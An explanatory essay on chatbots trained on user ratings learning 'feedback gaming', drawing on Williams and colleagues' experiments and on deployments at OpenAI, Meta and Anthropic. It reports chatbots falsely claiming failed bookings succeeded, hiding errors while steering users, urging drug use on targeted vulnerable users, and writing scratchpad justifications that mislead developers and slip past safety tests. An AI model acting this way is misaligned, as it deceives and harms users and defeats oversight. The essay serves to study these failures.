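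The red and blue result shows that the cue can be arbitrary. Williams and colleagues suggest that the gullibility notes may even have slowed learning by making the chatbot more careful with those users at first.

These controls don't show that a chatbot could pick out a 2% minority from subtle cues. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by g with a gameable user and lowers it by l with anyone else. It pays on average only if

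p × g > (1 − p) × l

where p is the share of gameable users among those the chatbot cannot tell apart. If the notes reveal who is gameable, p is close to 1 for those users, however rare they are. With no cue at all and 2% gameable, g would have to be more than 49 times l. A chatbot that kept the 75% and 20% rates in such a population would send about 93% of its harmful replies to users who mark them down, so training would probably discourage most of them. The 2% result therefore depends on how much a chatbot can learn about its users, and memory features and long conversations give it more to go on.

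### Safety data and filtering

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. They used two public collections of human preferences between safer and less safe replies, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. Even when safety data made up 75% of the total, it reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly.

They also used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to judge the thumbs-up examples and remove harmful conversations. They tried judging with a general instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits did not add up when they combined versions.

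In booking assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the filtered chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring, suggested trying a shorter film first and never mentioned the error. The user would eventually have discovered a false booking, but might never notice this kind of steering. Carroll compared the problem to "whack a mole", because removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive for another.

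The judge did not recognise this steering as harmful, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive. It also missed much of the subtle nudging in action advice.

In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. By the end of training, the judge was rejecting almost all therapy conversations. According to the blog post, the chatbot extrapolated from the milder replies that got through. Among those, slightly worse advice earned better ratings than good advice, so training pushed the chatbot further towards bad advice. If this is right, removing every harmful example is not enough, because training on the remaining examples can still teach harmful behaviour. The same judge could be more useful for blocking replies before users see them, at least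 where the harm is obvious.

### Tests that missed the change

Williams and colleagues expected standard safety tests to reveal the problem, because the harmful behaviour carried over to topics that the chatbots had not been trained on. For example, the chatbot trained on action advice also lied consistently about bookings. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, in which higher scores were worse.

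| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

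The answers test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions. The feedback test measures how much the chatbot's comments on a poem, argument or mathematical solution depend on what the user says about the work. The toxicity score is the chance that at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic.

A careful developer might have investigated the political chatbot, whose score for sycophancy in answers rose from 0.14 to 0.23. But the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original on all three tests. Adding safety data improved the scores further but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so the better scores could give a developer false confidence.

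A reader of the blog post asked what would happen if the test prompts described a gameable user, and one of the researchers replied that scores would probably be much worse. A developer who did not know which user trait to describe would still have to find it, for instance by inspecting conversations like those used in training.

### Reasoning that justifies the harm

The researchers also asked trained chatbots to write out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before replying. Training had not included scratchpads, so it had never directly rewarded any particular reasoning. The chatbots still tended to argue that their harmful advice was good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning* (RL stands for reinforcement learning).

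In the most extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user. The chatbot still recommended it, writing in one scratchpad that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". It advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts, which was the only time in the analysis that the researchers saw reasoning change its decision to encourage harm. Yet when they asked the chatbot whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it said no.

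Some scratchpads openly described exploiting a user's vulnerabilities, but justifications were much more common. Most of these justifications were framed as concern for the user, so they could mislead a developer who relies on written reasoning to detect bad intentions.

The scratchpads are weak evidence of why the chatbots acted as they did. By default, the reasoning was vague, and the researchers had to press the chatbot repeatedly to explain its motives. Using a scratchpad also changed the chatbot's behaviour in booking assistance, where it stopped inventing booking details but still didn't mention the error.

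### The objection that the users are simulated

A language model, rather than real people, rated all of these conversations. It followed instructions about what the user wanted, so the experiments show the effects of training on flawed ratings but not how often people give such ratings. In most environments the rating model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model the researchers were training, and its ratings may have quirks that people's do not.

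Williams and colleagues reply that their simulated users need only resemble a small minority of real ones, because the 2% experiment shows that training can target such a minority. They expect one to exist because some people reward agreement with their own views, some rate a reply before its bad effects appear, and some may deliberately reward harmful replies. Nearly everyone can also be deceived about things they cannot see, such as a failed booking. The reply makes the problem plausible, provided that the chatbot can tell who the vulnerable users are, but doesn't establish how common it would be.

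The researchers call parts of the set-up unrealistic, because the booking tool always fails and risky acts in action advice consistently lead to good experiences and higher ratings. They also consider it unrealistic to assume that all users are gameable, especially in therapy talk, so they ran the targeting experiment there. The conference version is more cautious than the preprint. Its abstract limits the main finding to "our settings", where the preprint referred to "domains of practical LLM usage".

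Williams and colleagues did not run the experiment with real people because deploying each new version of the chatbot and collecting fresh ratings would have been expensive. It could also have been unethical, since the chatbots might have learned to encourage drug use or violence in the people rating them.

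## How far the experiments extend the earlier argument, and what real users show

The 2024 theory concerns AI systems that earn reward from people whose evaluations they can change. The language-model experiments closely reproduce the first part of that condition, because the simulated user who reads a reply also rates it. Swaying the user can therefore raise the reward.

The experiments offer much less evidence that people change. Each training conversation starts with a new user and contains only one or two replies from the chatbot. The researchers did not measure users' preferences before and after, so the results could not show a lasting change.

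### Gaming or tampering?

Williams and colleagues chose the name "feedback gaming" for this reason. In an appendix, they adopted Tom Everitt and colleagues' distinction between exploiting a flaw in the process that computes reward and modifying that process. When a person's ratings are the reward, exploiting a flaw is gaming, while *feedback tampering* alters the rater, for example by changing her values. Williams and colleagues found gaming the more natural description of their results, but conceded that one could also describe them mathematically as tampering.

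That concession follows from the 2024 theory's broad definition of a cognitive state, which includes beliefs. A chatbot that lies to a user moves her into a state in which she gives higher ratings, so lying about a flight and turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist both count as influence. One way to separate the two cases is to imagine telling the user everything. If she would then withdraw her good rating, the chatbot had misinformed her, but she still judges by the same standard. If she would keep the rating, as converted Bob would, her standard has probably changed.

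The false booking counts as gaming by this test because the user wants a seat on the plane both before and after the lie, and would withdraw her rating if she learned that the booking tool had failed.

Action advice is harder to classify. A user who took up gambling and then learned what the chatbot had left out might feel deceived, or she might by then have come to like gambling. The simulation can't show which, because the researchers specified that users who take the risk have a good experience, but not whether it changes their mood, beliefs or tastes. This makes action advice the closest of the four environments to tampering.

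### Are the two cases manipulation?

Both cases meet three of the four criteria for manipulation from the 2023 paper.

| Criterion | False booking | Advice to take a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Users give low ratings when they hear about the error | Users who take the risk tend to rate later replies higher |
| Covertness | High, because users cannot see the error | Partial, because users see the advice but not what it omits |
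| Harm | Users have no booking and find out later | Users risk addiction, debt or injury, which the ratings don't reflect |
| Intent | Contested | Contested |

The best evidence of intent comes from therapy conversations, where the chatbot's advice depended on traits that predicted how a user would rate it. When the researchers confronted the chatbot, it sometimes admitted to tailoring its replies, although training had not taught it to explain them. But training makes well-rated replies more likely whether or not the chatbot represents ratings, so the same behaviour could arise without any plan.

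In booking assistance, the chatbot learned to lie to users in one training run and, in a separate run where a filter removed the lies from its training data, to talk them out of booking. Because the runs were separate, the results don't show a chatbot changing tactics, and the search for a tactic that worked may have happened entirely in training. Anyone who considers intent essential to manipulation can therefore accept all the results and still not call the behaviour manipulation.

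### Short conversations and long horizons

The experiments support the theory's claim that even a myopic system can learn forms of influence that work quickly. The therapy conversations and political questions each involved a single reply, and falsely claiming to have made a booking earned a good rating immediately.

With action advice, the user's good experience comes after the chatbot's first reply. Training reinforces every reply in a well-rated conversation, so the first reply gets credit for ratings that rise after the user acts on it.

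The theory's claim that changing a person can increase an AI's reward over a long enough horizon remains untested. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm than training with one or two steps. They concluded that their method was not good enough at optimising over many steps. If so, the result isn't evidence for or against the theory.

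A longer horizon might even have prevented the false bookings. A traveller turned away at the airport would give a terrible rating, and training that counted that rating would have favoured admitting the error. The theory's clickbait example works the same way.

### Known users and anonymous annotators

The experiments mainly add targeting to the theory. The 2024 examples follow one person at a time, whereas the experiments show that a chatbot can learn through training to exploit differences between people. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A trick that pleased 2% of annotators and annoyed the rest would usually lose reward. A chatbot trained on feedback from users can use the trick only on those who reward it. Annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because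 their messages reveal information about them.

Williams and colleagues compare the result to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Attackers usually plant backdoors deliberately, but this one arises from ordinary feedback, and the cue is a particular kind of user.

Annotators can also be deceived. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead real people who were judging answers to factual and coding questions. Williams's team regards the result as a conservative estimate of what would happen with users, who are easier to target. But a user who asked for code has an advantage over an annotator, because the user will probably run it and find out if it fails.

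### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take very harmful actions occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This is weak evidence that the training caused the chatbots' behavior, because those platforms may also attract more vulnerable people.

A closer parallel came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began restoring an earlier version three days later.

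The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

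The episode shows a learned behaviour in a widely used product. It does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It also provides no evidence that users' preferences changed.

OpenAI's checks also missed the problem. The model did well on standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy before release. Its user trials relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal the update had trained on, so a model that had learned to get good ratings would tend to do well in them.

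In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Under the 2024 theory, this could discourage flattery that users come to regret, but it could also reward slower forms of influence.

Sycophancy may not start with human ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces it through every saved version of models with fully open training pipelines and finds that it arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, before training on preferences. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, in which user ratings amplified a tendency that another reward had been restraining.

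### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta ran a cleaner test by varying how much weight training gave to user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can give to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. They trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Meta randomly assigned users to one of three chatbots, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

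| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The two chatbots trained on hearts learned to say goodbye more often. The one with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said it repeatedly, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original chatbot.

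The chatbots learned this behaviour, and because assignment was random, the weight on hearts probably caused the extra reactions. The needless goodbyes are a mild form of feedback gaming. Some of the extra hearts may reflect real enjoyment, since the chatbots also became more cheerful. The test counted reactions, so it cannot show whether anyone's preferences changed.

The heart predictor also created incentives for worse behaviour. It sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, and it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counter the bias against refusals. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where a chatbot that favours approval over good advice could do particular harm.

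Another Meta team decided against using such predictions directly as a reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict signals such as a thumbs up or whether a user would continue the conversation, but found them "unsuitable for direct optimization" in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

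- Users often skip rating a clarifying question and rate the final answer, so the models favour long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the models can score the type of conversation instead of the reply.
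- The models give too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

These flaws are evidence of an incentive, because a chatbot could raise its score by exploiting any of them. The team used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies for training data. The main reward came from a model of paid annotators' preferences, which also had problems. On user conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, yet a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%.

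Meta still judged each version by engagement in week-long trials. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% among active users. This resembles the selection for long-term influence that the 2023 paper warned about. The gains could come from better characters or from users growing attached to them, and there is no way to tell which from the trials.

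### What Claude's users approve of

Anthropic's ratings data suggest that real users sometimes reward the kind of reply that simulated users rewarded. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers had a Claude model classify more than 500,000 interactions, rated by users between late 2024 and late 2025, by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, a chatbot might confirm a delusion, or write personal messages that the user sends unchanged. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions received a thumbs up more often than average.

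This is evidence of an incentive, since training on these ratings would tend to favour such replies. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and the researchers could not know how the same users would have rated different replies. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort beliefs. That is far less than the 2% of users who were gameable in Williams's experiment, but it is a share of conversations rather than people and excludes less severe cases.

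The researchers also looked for signs that users had been harmed. Ratings were above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they appeared to have judged or acted against their own values. Users in the latter group often expressed regret. Developers can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to detect harm that users notice, but not false beliefs that users still hold.

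In the December sample, most users who had acted on false beliefs still expressed belief in them, much like converted Bob. This is the closest any of these studies of real users comes to showing a changed preference. But it shows a change in belief, and how long that change lasted cannot be known from a single conversation. Many users had also sought validation, so the chatbot may have strengthened a belief they already held.

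The researchers then tested whether Anthropic's training rewards this behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, picked the best reply to each prompt. Disempowering replies were about as common among its choices as in the original sample. The preference model had not strongly learned the incentive in users' ratings, but it did not correct the behaviour either.

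### Asking users what they want

If a system can game clicks and ratings, one alternative is to ask people what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, developed a way for users to steer a recommender system by typing requests. Williams, Dragan and Milli are among the co-authors. The method adds a user's request to the signals a platform already uses:

score(u, i, r) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i) + w_c · v(u, i, r)

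The first part is the usual score for user u and item i. Each fₖ is a signal, such as the predicted chance of a like, and wₖ is its weight. In the second part, v estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item given her request r, and w_c is the weight on that estimate. In experiments, Carroll and colleagues ranked films separately on the two parts and combined the ranks, which worked better than adding the raw scores.

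Asking a language model to judge every item for every request would be too slow, so the researchers collected 220,000 such judgements about films and trained a faster model to imitate them. The faster model turns each request and each film into a list of numbers and multiplies the two lists to estimate v. It can compute the films' numbers in advance, so a new request needs only one calculation by a language model.

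They tested the method on 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for films using only genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using both the filters and typed requests. The order varied between participants.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
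| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in films marked "Interested". The study was small, and its participants were probably keener on film than most people. It measured satisfaction during a short session and did not test whether recommendations changed anyone's preferences.

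Requests do block one kind of gaming, because the system estimates v from the request and a description of the item, so a feed cannot raise v by provoking a click. But what people ask for also depends on what they have seen. One participant wrote a detailed request, then decided she didn't want exactly what she had asked for and saw value in being vaguer. That may be useful reflection, but over months a feed could shape requests in more harmful ways. Platforms also usually choose the weights in such formulas through user trials. If they judge those trials by engagement, they may give requests little weight whenever following them reduces clicks.

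The timing of a request matters too. The viewer in the true-crime example could ask for cooking videos on her first day, and a large enough w_c would keep the feed from showing her the twenty true-crime videos that change her taste. If she made her first request after watching them, she might ask for more true crime, and CTRL-Rec would treat that as what she wants. A standing request made on the first day would protect her earlier taste, but could also keep it from changing unless she remembered to revise the request.
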